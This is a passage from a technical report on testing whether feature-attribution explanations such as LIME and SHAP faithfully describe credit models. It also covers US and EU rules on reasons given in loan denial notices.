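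The result also depends on how testers measure similarity. For one method, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports similarities after scrambling of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, but 0.45 to 0.56 on a third. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on models for medical images, the old and new heatmaps had an overall similarity of 0.963, but their top tenths overlapped by only 10.9%, almost exactly what chance would produce. The overlap of the top k features is the right measure for a top-feature display, because users see only those features.

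LIME and Shapley methods run the model to produce their explanations, so their output depends on it, unlike an edge detector's. The finished letter may still not reflect the model, for example if the software loads an old model or a template always prints the same reasons. To catch this, the bank can train spare models on shuffled outcomes and compare their letters with the real ones. Some overlap is normal, since an applicant who differs from the reference in only two features will get those two as reasons from almost any model. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, accounts for this overlap by scrambling the model five times and comparing the scrambled versions' explanations with each other as well. The trained model's explanations should resemble the scrambled ones no more than the scrambled ones resemble each other.

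### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing features can produce cases unlike anything in the training data. If a tester keeps only the words "funny" and "moment" from a film review, the result is something no reviewer would write. If the model's score then falls, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be responding erratically to odd input. Altering a loan application can likewise produce an impossible customer, with four missed payments in the past year but none in the past two years.

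The strange input can make a useless list look good by happening to lower the score, or make an accurate list look bad by keeping the score high. In *ERASER*, a model that answered yes/no questions was on average 0.154 more confident when given only LIME's top words than when given the whole passage. The rest of the passage may have counted against the answer, or the fragments may have distorted the model's output, but the measure doesn't show which.

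One remedy is to make the altered cases more natural. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy instead of a blank patch. Yeh and colleagues removed whole squares, because a single missing pixel can mostly be inferred from its neighbours. For loans, the tester can change linked fields together or take the replacement values from real approved applicants.

The tester can go further and fill each gap with values that usually occur alongside the remaining ones, as the conditional version of SHAP does. This keeps cases close to the real data, as Sarpong and Commey note, but it can weaken a removal test. If the tester removes a high card balance and fills the gap with the balance that such applicants usually have, the new value may also be high, and the score will hardly change.

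A third approach is to retrain the model. In a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the tester deletes the top-ranked features from all the training data and trains a new model, so the gaps are normal inputs for that model. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this test on images, where accuracy should drop sharply if the deleted pixels mattered. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a new model can reach the same accuracy in another way. If the bank deletes missed payments in the past year, the new model may rely on missed payments in the past two years and do just as well, even though the original model used the deleted feature. Retraining tests how well a new model can do without a feature, but an applicant's letter has to be right about the model that refused the loan. Replacing values in that model is therefore the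 better test, even though it creates unusual inputs.

### A minimum set of checks

For the loan letter, five checks cover the main ways the list can fail to match the model. The bank should keep their results with the calculation settings it already records.

| Check | Warning sign | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Run the stored application through the model again | The score differs from the one behind the decision | Model version, date, both scores |
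| For a random sample of refusals, remove the listed features, then keep only them | The lists do little better than random lists of the same length | Purpose of the display, main measure, k, sample size, results for real and random lists |
| Repeat with a second way of replacing values | The verdict changes | Both replacement rules, and how many altered applications contradict themselves |
| Produce letters from a spare model with a planted feature | The feature is missing from the top k | How the bank planted it, the spare model's accuracy on new cases, recall and precision |
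| Produce letters from several models trained on shuffled outcomes | Their lists match the real model's more closely than they match each other | Number of models, random seeds, both overlaps |

The first two checks can run on live decisions every month. The others test the method and software, so the bank needs to repeat them only when it changes the model, the reference or the settings.

These measures have no natural pass mark, because a fall of 6 points means different things in different models. But with ten features and k = 2, there are only 45 possible lists, so the bank can score them all and report that its list was, say, among the best three for 95% of the sampled refusals.

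An average can hide a group of applicants whose letters are consistently wrong, such as those with no credit history. So the bank should also record the refusals with the worst results and have someone read those letters alongside the applications.

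## How a readable display can misdescribe the model

When the checks show that refusal letters don't match the model, the bank has to find out why before it can fix them. Most of the usual causes leave the wording clear, so an applicant has no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Many small contributions

Short lists work badly for models whose scores depend on many features. Suppose a model with 40 features refuses an applicant who scored 28 points below the reference. A high card balance accounted for 5 of those points, a missed payment for 4, and the other 38 features for half a point each, or 19 in total.

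| Reasons shown | Points covered | Share of the 28 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 32% |
| 4 | 10 | 36% |
| 10 | 13 | 46% |
| 29 | 22.5 | 80% |

The two reasons here explain less than a third of the refusal, but an applicant who reads them will probably assume that they explain most of it. By contrast, in the loan example with five features, two reasons covered 24 of the 31 points lost, or 77%.

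The bank can calculate this share for every refusal and investigate those where it is low. It should divide by the total points lost, not by the net gap between the applicant and the reference. If an applicant lost 30 points on some features and gained 25 on others, two reasons together worth 12 points would cover 240% of the net gap but 40% of the loss.

A longer list hardly helps this applicant. Grouping the small contributions helps if they belong together. If 20 of them concern recent borrowing and the model is additive, they total 10 points, more than either printed reason. If they have nothing in common, the bank can only tell the applicant that many small factors made up most of the loss, which is accurate but gives the applicant little to act on. A lender who wants short and nearly complete explanations needs a model with fewer features.

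### Two features with the same information

A credit file might record both the share of a card limit that a customer has used and the share still free, although each determines the other. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, showed that counting such a copy as a separate feature can change the features' contributions without changing any score. Their example uses the conditional version of Shapley values, which fills in unknown features with values that usually accompany the known ones.

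Suppose a missed payment adds 4 points to a risk score and a high balance adds 6, and the two are unrelated. If the calculation also includes an exact copy of the balance feature, whichever of the two balance features comes first in an ordering is credited with all 6 points, so each averages 3 points across all orderings.

| Features counted | Missed payment | Share of limit used | Share of limit free |
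|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4 | 6 | not counted |
| Three | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The main reason changes from the balance to the missed payment. The same split can conceal discrimination. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a harmless-looking feature duplicates a sensitive one, two fairness audits of the same model can reach different figures because one counts the duplicate and the other doesn't.

The interventional version gives no credit to a feature the model doesn't use, but the result depends on which of two correlated features the model happened to learn to use. If the model relies on a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity, a letter that lists the postcode is faithful to the model but doesn't tell the reader that the postcode is linked to ethnicity.

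Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the purpose. They trained a model on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and set up to ten features to their averages in each order. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional contribution is exactly the change from setting it to its average. That property still makes the interventional version right for an applicant who wants to change the result. As *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains, the conditional version can reveal hidden dependencies, so an auditor may prefer it when looking for the influence of a sensitive feature that the bank left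 out of the model.

Strong correlations between features are the warning sign. The builder can remove a near-copy from the calculation, or group it beforehand with the feature it duplicates, and see whether the list changes. This works well for obvious duplicates, but with a correlation of 0.7 it is much less clear whether two fields record one fact or two. Another proposal is to assign importance to causes ahead of their effects, but Kumar and colleagues object that the results are sensitive to how much the builder knows about the causes. FinRegLab, a US research centre, tested explanation tools on credit models and found some reliable, though none was best at every task. It advised care in reading the results because so many credit features are correlated.

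### Explanations too simple for the model

Some behaviour doesn't fit LIME's simple additive models. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia photographs "retro". Greying out one patch leaves the rest of the photo sepia, so no single patch matters much. LIME still ranks the patches, and the top one might happen to show an old car. A viewer would find that a sensible reason, even if the model would also call a sepia photo of a new laptop "retro".

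Tabular data can cause similar problems. Suppose a fraud score rises by 6 points when the address on an application differs from the one on the credit file. The customer has a Leeds address on both, and the reference customer has a London address on both.

| Address on application | Address on credit file | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Leeds | 0 |
| London | Leeds | 6 |
| Leeds | London | 6 |
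| London | London | 0 |

If these four cases count equally, the best additive model predicts 3 points for each of them, so both addresses get a contribution of zero. A Shapley calculation also gives them zero, because the first address to change adds 6 points and the second removes them. The addresses will therefore never appear on a list of top features, even though the score jumps when a customer moves house and updates only one record. A very narrow kernel gives each address −6, which is right for a single change, but it predicts 12 points if both addresses change, and the true score is 0.

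A poor fit reveals this problem, since the equally weighted additive model explains none of the variation between the four cases. But checking the fit may not reveal the sepia problem. If the "retro" score falls steadily as more of the photo turns grey, an additive model of the patches will fit very well and still mislead the viewer. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the fit alone, because LIME's fit stayed almost constant across several ways of preparing the data, even though they produced different contributions.

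The builder can add a feature for what the model really uses, such as "overall colour" or "the addresses match", but must first guess what that is. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest choosing between several kinds of simple model by how well each one fits. A small decision tree could express the address rule exactly, but the explanation would no longer be a list of top features.

### Unstable lists

Methods that use random sampling can produce a different list on each run, as Hwang and colleagues found with credit data. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a test of whether a sampled ranking is reliable. They tried it on Shapley explanations for 30 people from a German credit dataset with 20 features. At a 5% error rate, the test couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of them.

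Their remedy is to keep sampling until the test confirms the top k. For two neighbouring features, the number of samples each one needs is roughly

n = z² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / gap²

where the gap is the difference between the two contributions, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much single samples vary, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If single samples have a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes about 31 samples per feature to separate contributions that are 1 point apart, and about 3,100 if they are 0.1 apart. In the experiments, errors stayed within the chosen limit whenever the sampling finished, but one version often ran out of its budget when it had to put five features in order. More sampling is unlikely to change a confirmed ranking, but the ranking can still be unfaithful.

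In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure how far down a feature list the order can be trusted. They ran each method 50 times per case and counted how many features, starting from the top, had contributions that overlapped little with one another across runs. With a random forest, this reliable part of the list was at least as long for SHAP as for LIME in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. In artificial data, it became shorter as more features shared the same range of importance, so a model with 40 features is likely to have a less stable list than a model with five.

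Changing a setting doesn't always change the top of the list. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested sorting a feature's values into bands and found that SHAP's contributions shifted by up to about 5% of the total. That was enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, but the top never changed.

Retraining the model can have a larger effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets after retraining with new random seeds. In their credit example, income is the top feature in about half of the retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio is the top feature in the other half. They proved that no ranking can always be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated, because if two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, any fixed ranking that doesn't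 report a tie is wrong about one of the models.

These results are about a model's overall behaviour, but a refusal letter only has to be right about the model that refused the loan. After retraining, a different reason may be correct. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the contributions over at least 25 models, which cuts reversals to below 1% but produces ties, and the average doesn't describe any one of those models. A bank could solve this by scoring applicants with the average of the 25 models' scores, because Shapley contributions to an average score are the averages of the separate contributions, but it would then have to run 25 models for every decision.

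Testers should measure how stable the top of the list is. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), six models' overall rankings of 47 features were very similar, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because the models agreed on which features hardly mattered. Their top-five lists overlapped by only 0.44 on average. Overlap here is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear on either list, so two lists of five with three features in common score 0.43. When the researchers retrained a neural network, its top-five lists overlapped by 0.38, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for two models made of decision trees.

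### When methods disagree

Data scientists often explain the same prediction with several methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered conflicting explanations. They checked whether the top features, their order and their direction matched. Nearly all said the numbers from different methods can't be compared directly.

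The researchers turned these answers into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two lists have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position. Suppose one method lists a missed payment, a high balance and a short history, while another lists a missed payment, a short history and recent applications. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 1/3.

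They then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. One test used a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features. Feature agreement on the top five was fairly high, but any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two full rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, and on news sentences the rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. But LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 on images divided into large patches.

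Random sampling explains little of the disagreement between methods, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for each method's results to stabilize. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because a plain gradient measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each feature, while Kernel SHAP divides the difference between the output and a reference value among the features. The remedy is to choose the method that suits the purpose of the list. Tests on models with known answers can then rule out bad implementations, but they can't remove disagreement between methods that measure different things.

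Few practitioners in a second survey had a systematic approach to disagreements. Of the 14 who had met disagreements and said how they dealt with them, seven used a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no solution. The paper's headline figure of 86% is these 12 people out of 14.

### True of the model, misleading about the world

A list can describe the model correctly and still give readers a false idea of the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens with *suppressor variables*, features that help a model only by cancelling noise in another feature. In one example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so the model uses age to detect unusually high readings.

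Suppose, using invented numbers, that normal blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age. The risk score is the number of points above normal, or blood pressure − 100 − age/2. Suppose also that the disease is equally common at every age. The reference patient is a 40-year-old with a reading of 120, who scores 0.

| Patient's age | Blood pressure | Contribution of blood pressure | Contribution of age | Score |
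|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 140 | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 150 | +30 | −10 | 20 |
| 80 | 140 | +20 | −20 | 0 |

The display for the 60-year-old shows that age lowered the score by 10 points. This is true of the model, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that growing older protects against the disease.

A feature that carries no information about the outcome on its own can rank as high as a useful one. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two features, one containing a signal plus noise and the other containing only correlated noise. In the best linear model, the second feature's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the first's, where c is the correlation between the two features' noise, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the first and second features. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is 1.25 times s₂, the two weights are equal in size.

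LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can all give credit to suppressors, which are features that improve predictions only by correcting for other features. Removal tests don't reveal this, because the model predicts worse without them. In a fairness audit, a large contribution from a patient's sex could mean that the model treats sex as evidence of disease or that it uses sex to correct another measurement, and the list alone doesn't show which.

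The builder can look for suppressors by checking each feature separately against the outcome. If the disease is equally common in every age group but age has large contributions, age may be a suppressor. Features that matter only in combination, like the two addresses, can also look irrelevant in this check. A family of methods called Pattern builds the same idea into the explanation by relating the model's output to one feature at a time. It correctly gives no credit to the suppressors in Haufe and colleagues' examples, and newer versions extend it to more complex models under certain conditions. But a display that leaves out age doesn't fully describe what the model did. If the builder understands how age and blood pressure are related, combining them works better, as in "Your blood pressure is 20 points above normal for your age."

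Nobody knows how often suppressors distort real displays. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) suggests that the effect varies widely between fields and recommends simulations with realistic data for which the builder knows the right answer.

### Choosing the list that looks right

When methods disagree, people may keep the list that looks most sensible. Krishna and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of conflicting explanations, and about a third of the reasons participants gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. One participant remarked that a method had marked only sensitive features such as age and race as important, which could be a sign of bias in the data. A team that drops a method because it produces lists like that may lose its best evidence that the model is biased.

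Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of five methods has a 70% chance of showing it in the top features. A designer who chooses one method in advance has a 70% chance of seeing the fault. A designer who tries all five and keeps the most sensible list sees it only if all five show it, because a list that hides the fault looks more sensible. If the methods succeed or fail independently, that chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Real methods often miss the same faults, so the drop would usually be smaller.

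A list that leaves out odd features such as "applied on a Tuesday" will probably do better in a legibility test, because readers find features like "high card balance" easier to explain. But omitting the odd ones hides a sign that the model is bad. A model's owner can also manipulate explanations on purpose.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents had evaluated explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge. This comparison is a good way to find faults in a model but a poor way to choose an explanation method. Haufe and colleagues note that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a real pattern that nobody knew about.

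The bank should therefore choose the method, reference and settings using models with planted faults, before anyone sees a list from the real model. After that, an odd-looking list is a reason to investigate the model. Staff who want to change the method should have to record why and keep the old lists. These steps won't reveal a fault that the chosen method can't detect, so the bank still needs to test the model's accuracy and fairness directly.

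## Reasons given in credit denial notices

US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. This requirement settles some questions that builders of top-feature explanations elsewhere can decide for themselves, but it leaves others open, including which reference to compare the applicant with and how to treat features that act together.

### What US law requires

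The duty to give reasons for denying credit comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of the decision. A refusal must either include a statement of reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for one within 60 days, so a lawful refusal letter may contain no reasons.

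When the lender does give reasons, it must state the principal ones and be specific. It can't just cite internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. A phrase like "an affordability profile outside our current lending parameters" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, fills in the details:

| Question | Answer in the official interpretation |
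|---|---|
| How many reasons? | No fixed number, but more than four are not likely to help the applicant |
| Which features can appear? | Only those the scoring system actually scored |
| Can the lender leave out a principal reason that looks odd? | No, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with credit ("age of automobile") |
| Must the letter say how the feature counted against the applicant? | No, "length of residence" is enough |
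| What if one fact leads to automatic refusal? | The letter must name that fact, such as a bankruptcy |
| What if the applicant passes the model but a loan officer then refuses? | The reasons must come from the officer's review |

The official comment advises against giving more than four reasons but doesn't prohibit it, and it cites no evidence for that number. Lenders and researchers often treat four as a legal maximum. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), for example, describes the notice as a statement of no more than four reasons. A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does limit the list of key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. Lenders must disclose up to four of these factors, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. A lender can't use that list in place of its own reasons for the refusal.

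These rules put faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the bank has to list it, however strange it looks. The rules are less strict about legibility. A letter that lists "number of accounts" as a reason meets the standard, although the applicant can't tell whether the number was too high or too low. The bank should add the direction and the applicant's own value, which the rules allow.

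### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The duty to give reasons still applies, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how it applies to complex models. Circular 2022-03 had confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must give applicants accurate reasons, as other lenders must. It also reminded them to check the accuracy of any method that only approximates the model. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

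The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which was published on April 22 and took effect on July 21. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results, even without intent. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary includes no change to refusal notices, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule kept the notice requirements.

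The notices also still serve much of their purpose of preventing discrimination. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Shanklin and colleagues note that this mainly deters lenders from openly using a characteristic such as race or sex, which is still illegal. The deterrent works only if the stated reasons are faithful, since a lender could otherwise hide the real reason behind an innocent one.

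### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues designed their method for these notices, and Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for it. It has four steps.

1. **Group related features.** Several measures of late payment, for example, become one factor that the bank can explain to an applicant.
2. **Choose a reference.** This is a set of values for which the model would approve the loan.
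3. **Divide the gap.** Baseline Shapley splits the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors.
4. **Name the largest contributors.** These become the reasons in the letter.

The first step can change the letter. One of their two refused applicants had an 85.8% predicted chance of default, far above the 25% limit for approval. These were the largest contributions to the gap in log-odds between this applicant and the reference:

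| Features counted separately | Share of gap | Features grouped | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days late, past 12 months | 31.3% | Late payments | 75.7% |
| Amount now past due | 28.9% | Age of oldest account | 30.2% |
| Age of oldest account | 26.5% | | |
| Accounts 60 days late, past 6 months | 16.6% | | |

The grouped shares add up to more than 100% because balances counted slightly in the applicant's favour. If the features were kept separate, a letter with two reasons would list late payments twice and leave out the short credit history. Grouping the features makes room for both problems.

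Nair and colleagues also required that the model's predicted risk never fall as a feature increases if experts expect risk to rise with that feature, as they do with the number of late accounts. Otherwise a letter could list too few late accounts as a reason for denial. They imposed this condition on six of the ten features in a neural network without losing accuracy. On the usual scale for such models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the constrained network scored 0.797 on new cases and the unconstrained one scored 0.787.

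They also object to models whose scores jump when an input changes slightly. If a model sorts incomes into bands, two applicants with almost the same income can get different decisions, and the bank has no sensible way to explain why. Models made of many decision trees have a milder version of this problem because their jumps are smaller.

### Which approved applicant to compare with

Any approved reference works in the calculation, and Nair and colleagues describe several:

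- **Values at or near the best possible.** They call this a common practice.
- **A percentile of each feature, such as the median.** They consider this more reasonable.
- **The nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant.** This shows the smallest change that would have been enough. But the bank only estimates where the approval line lies, and each applicant gets a different reference, which is hard to explain to customers.
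- **The nearest such point that changes only certain features.** This suits applicants who can change some things more easily than others.

The applicant described earlier had a 29.4% chance of default, just over the 25% limit. The reference, built from the 75th percentile of each feature, was far below the limit. On the log-odds scale, the applicant is 3.24 units from the reference but only 0.22 units from approval. About 93% of the gap that the method divides therefore lies between the reference and an applicant whom the bank would barely have approved.

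Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line, for three reasons. The bank has to explain in the notice why it refused the application instead of approving it, so it should compare the applicant with the standard for approval. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation already compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. And one purpose of the notice is to teach applicants where they fell short of qualifying, rather than where they fall short of an ideal customer.

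The other example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with all applicants. A lender may use either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results. The two methods can give different reasons, as the loan from the start of this report shows. The applicant scored 41, the pass mark is 60 and the model is additive. The figures for the two new references are invented.

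| Feature | Typical approved applicant (70) | Applicants just above the pass mark (61) | All applicants (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −14 | −13 | −10 |
| Card balance | −10 | −2 | −3 |
| Age of oldest account | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Recent applications | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Income | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| **Total** | **−29** | **−20** | **−14** |

Compared with people just above the pass mark, this applicant's second reason is a short credit history. Compared with either of the other references, it is the card balance. In this example, people who barely pass also tend to have high balances, so the balance doesn't separate the applicant from them. But paying down the cards would still raise the score by up to ten points, and the letter based on the reference nearest the pass mark doesn't mention the balance. That reference is best for answering "Why was I refused?", but a reference near the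 pass mark doesn't always produce the best advice.

A bank that compares a refused applicant with people near the pass mark still has to choose which people to use, and that choice can change the main reason given. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of their available card credit. The late payment was the main reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed. When the comparison was limited to those with more similar payment histories, who used 27% of their credit on average, the main reason was card borrowing. The bank should decide in advance how far above the pass mark the comparison group extends and whether its members must resemble the applicant in other ways.

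The official methods compare the points an applicant received for each factor, which works for an additive scorecard. Most newer models don't give separate points for each factor. A bank with such a model can average Baseline Shapley contributions over the comparison group instead.

### When two factors count only together

Choosing a good reference still leaves open how to treat interactions between factors. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the Shapley ranking leaves out the two factors that matter most to the applicant. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so credit history and card use get 2 each and rank below the other two factors.

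| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect of 4 equally between two factors, so a letter with two reasons names the other two, late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the factors that share the joint effect would remove all of it. Suppose the applicant is 3.5 over the limit for approval and the credit bureau has recorded the card use wrongly. Correcting that entry would lead to approval, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. Correcting either factor named in the letter would not be enough by itself.

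Shanklin and colleagues point out a problem with the obvious remedy, which is to rank factors by how much the score would improve if each one changed alone. It fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the bankruptcy and the court judgment earlier. If a short history, high card use or both triggered the penalty of 4, changing only one of them for an applicant with both would have no effect. The new ranking would put both factors at the bottom even though they cause the model's largest penalty, while their Shapley contributions would still be 2 each.

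The regulation requires the letter to include the principal reasons but doesn't define "principal" for factors that act together, so either ranking could fit its wording. Splitting the effect is reasonable if a principal reason is one that accounts for a large share of the gap. It is harder to defend if the notice is meant to help people find errors and improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank using the Shapley ranking has to justify it in light of that purpose, but they don't propose an alternative rule.

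The bank can calculate both rankings for every refusal. In the first example, a letter with four reasons would solve the problem by naming all four factors. With a longer list of candidates, the bank could reserve a place for any factor that would lead to approval if it alone were corrected. In the either-or case, the bank could name both factors in one line and explain that the penalty applies unless both improve. The regulation doesn't require these additions, but they take little extra work because the bank already has the scores it needs from the Shapley calculation.

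### Tests of commercial explanation tools

Many lenders buy their explanation software. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to test tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, along with free ones such as LIME and SHAP. They used credit bureau records from across the US for 2009 to 2017. The companies applied their tools to the same four models of credit card lending. According to FinRegLab's shorter account of the project, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the simplest model was a logistic regression with more than forty features and the most complex was a neural network with several hundred.

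The researchers didn't know the true reasons for each refusal, so they compared the tools with simple alternatives. They asked three questions about the features that a tool named:

- **Fidelity.** Does the model also tend to refuse other applicants with similar values of these features? And if the features improve, does the predicted risk fall by more than it does for random features, or for other features closely correlated with the named ones?
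- **Consistency.** Do different tools name the same features for the same applicant?
- **Usability.** Could the applicant get approval within a year by changing these features?

Some tools passed both parts of the fidelity test on simple and complex models, while others did no better than choosing features at random. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models, so the choice of tool matters most for the models whose results staff are least able to check.

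The tools with high fidelity mostly agreed with each other, and many of their disagreements were about the level of detail. A simple model might have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a complex one has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may pick different ones. Grouping related features removed most of these differences, which supports the first step of the Wells Fargo procedure.

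In the usability test, changing only a few features was unlikely to turn a refusal into an approval, even when the best tools had chosen them. Changing broader groups of related features could plausibly do so. A denial letter therefore shouldn't imply that fixing the listed problems will bring approval.

The researchers could not test how lenders turn a model's features into the reasons they print in denial letters, because the data provider hid the names of some features. Blattner and Spiess ask how much information is lost when a lender compresses hundreds or thousands of features into four standard phrases. Even if a tool identifies the right features, the bank could attach the wrong phrase to them. The study's results are also anonymous, so a bank can't use them to choose a supplier. But it can copy the method and require any tool it buys to beat random and closely correlated features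 on the bank's own model.

### Whether applicants understand the notices

US lenders have sent these notices for decades, but no published study seems to have tested whether refused applicants understand them. The closest studies use invented decisions or ask experts.

In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), people read short descriptions of loan customers and chose between explanations. In one case, the bank would have refused the customer if they had had more than six credit inquiries in six months. One version stated only this condition. Another added that applying for new loans could have increased the number of inquiries, and a third referred more vaguely to "activities requiring a credit inquiry". Choices like these show which wording people prefer but don't test whether they understand it.

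In *The explanation dialogues*, the experts disagreed about how easy it was to understand explanations that describe a change that would lead to a different decision. They liked that customers could check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. One expert thought such an explanation would make a customer happy by showing how to improve, but wouldn't help someone judge the risk of discrimination. A US notice is supposed to serve both purposes, so a test of its wording would need questions about both.

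A bank could run such a test cheaply with the counterfactual questions described earlier. It should compare the legal minimum, such as "length of residence", with a version that adds the direction of its effect and the applicant's value. If the minimum wording misleads many readers, the bank will know that complying with the regulation isn't enough to inform its customers.

### The European rules

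European law gives people a right to an explanation but doesn't prescribe a list of principal reasons. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to know (case C-203/22).

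The court held that she can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that telling a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

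That suggestion favours explaining how different information would have changed the score over only listing features. If a letter names "card balance", the customer learns which information counted. Adding "with a balance of 30% of your limit, your score would have been 51, still below the 60 needed" brings the letter much closer to what the court described.

The EU consumer credit rules in Directive 2023/2225 have applied since 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The lender has to tell refused applicants about these rights, but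 it doesn't have to list its reasons in the refusal.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a third right. People significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Most systems for assessing people's credit count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will often add little for consumer loans.

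It is less clear when this right will take effect. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged, but it would delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the right depends on those rules. A lender should check the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act, and can meanwhile prepare its explanations to satisfy the GDPR and the consumer credit rules, which already apply.

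## Showing the internal features of language models

A credit model has a fixed set of named inputs, so a refusal letter can list the ones that mattered. A chatbot's only inputs are the words it was given, which often make a poor list of reasons. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot to refund a late fee, and the chatbot reads the question and 2,000 words of bank policy before writing an 80-word answer. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each input word has a separate contribution to each piece. Counting in whole words, the policy alone makes 160,000 contributions. If the bank adds these up for each input word, the top of the list might be "fee", "late" and "customer", from which the customer would learn almost nothing.

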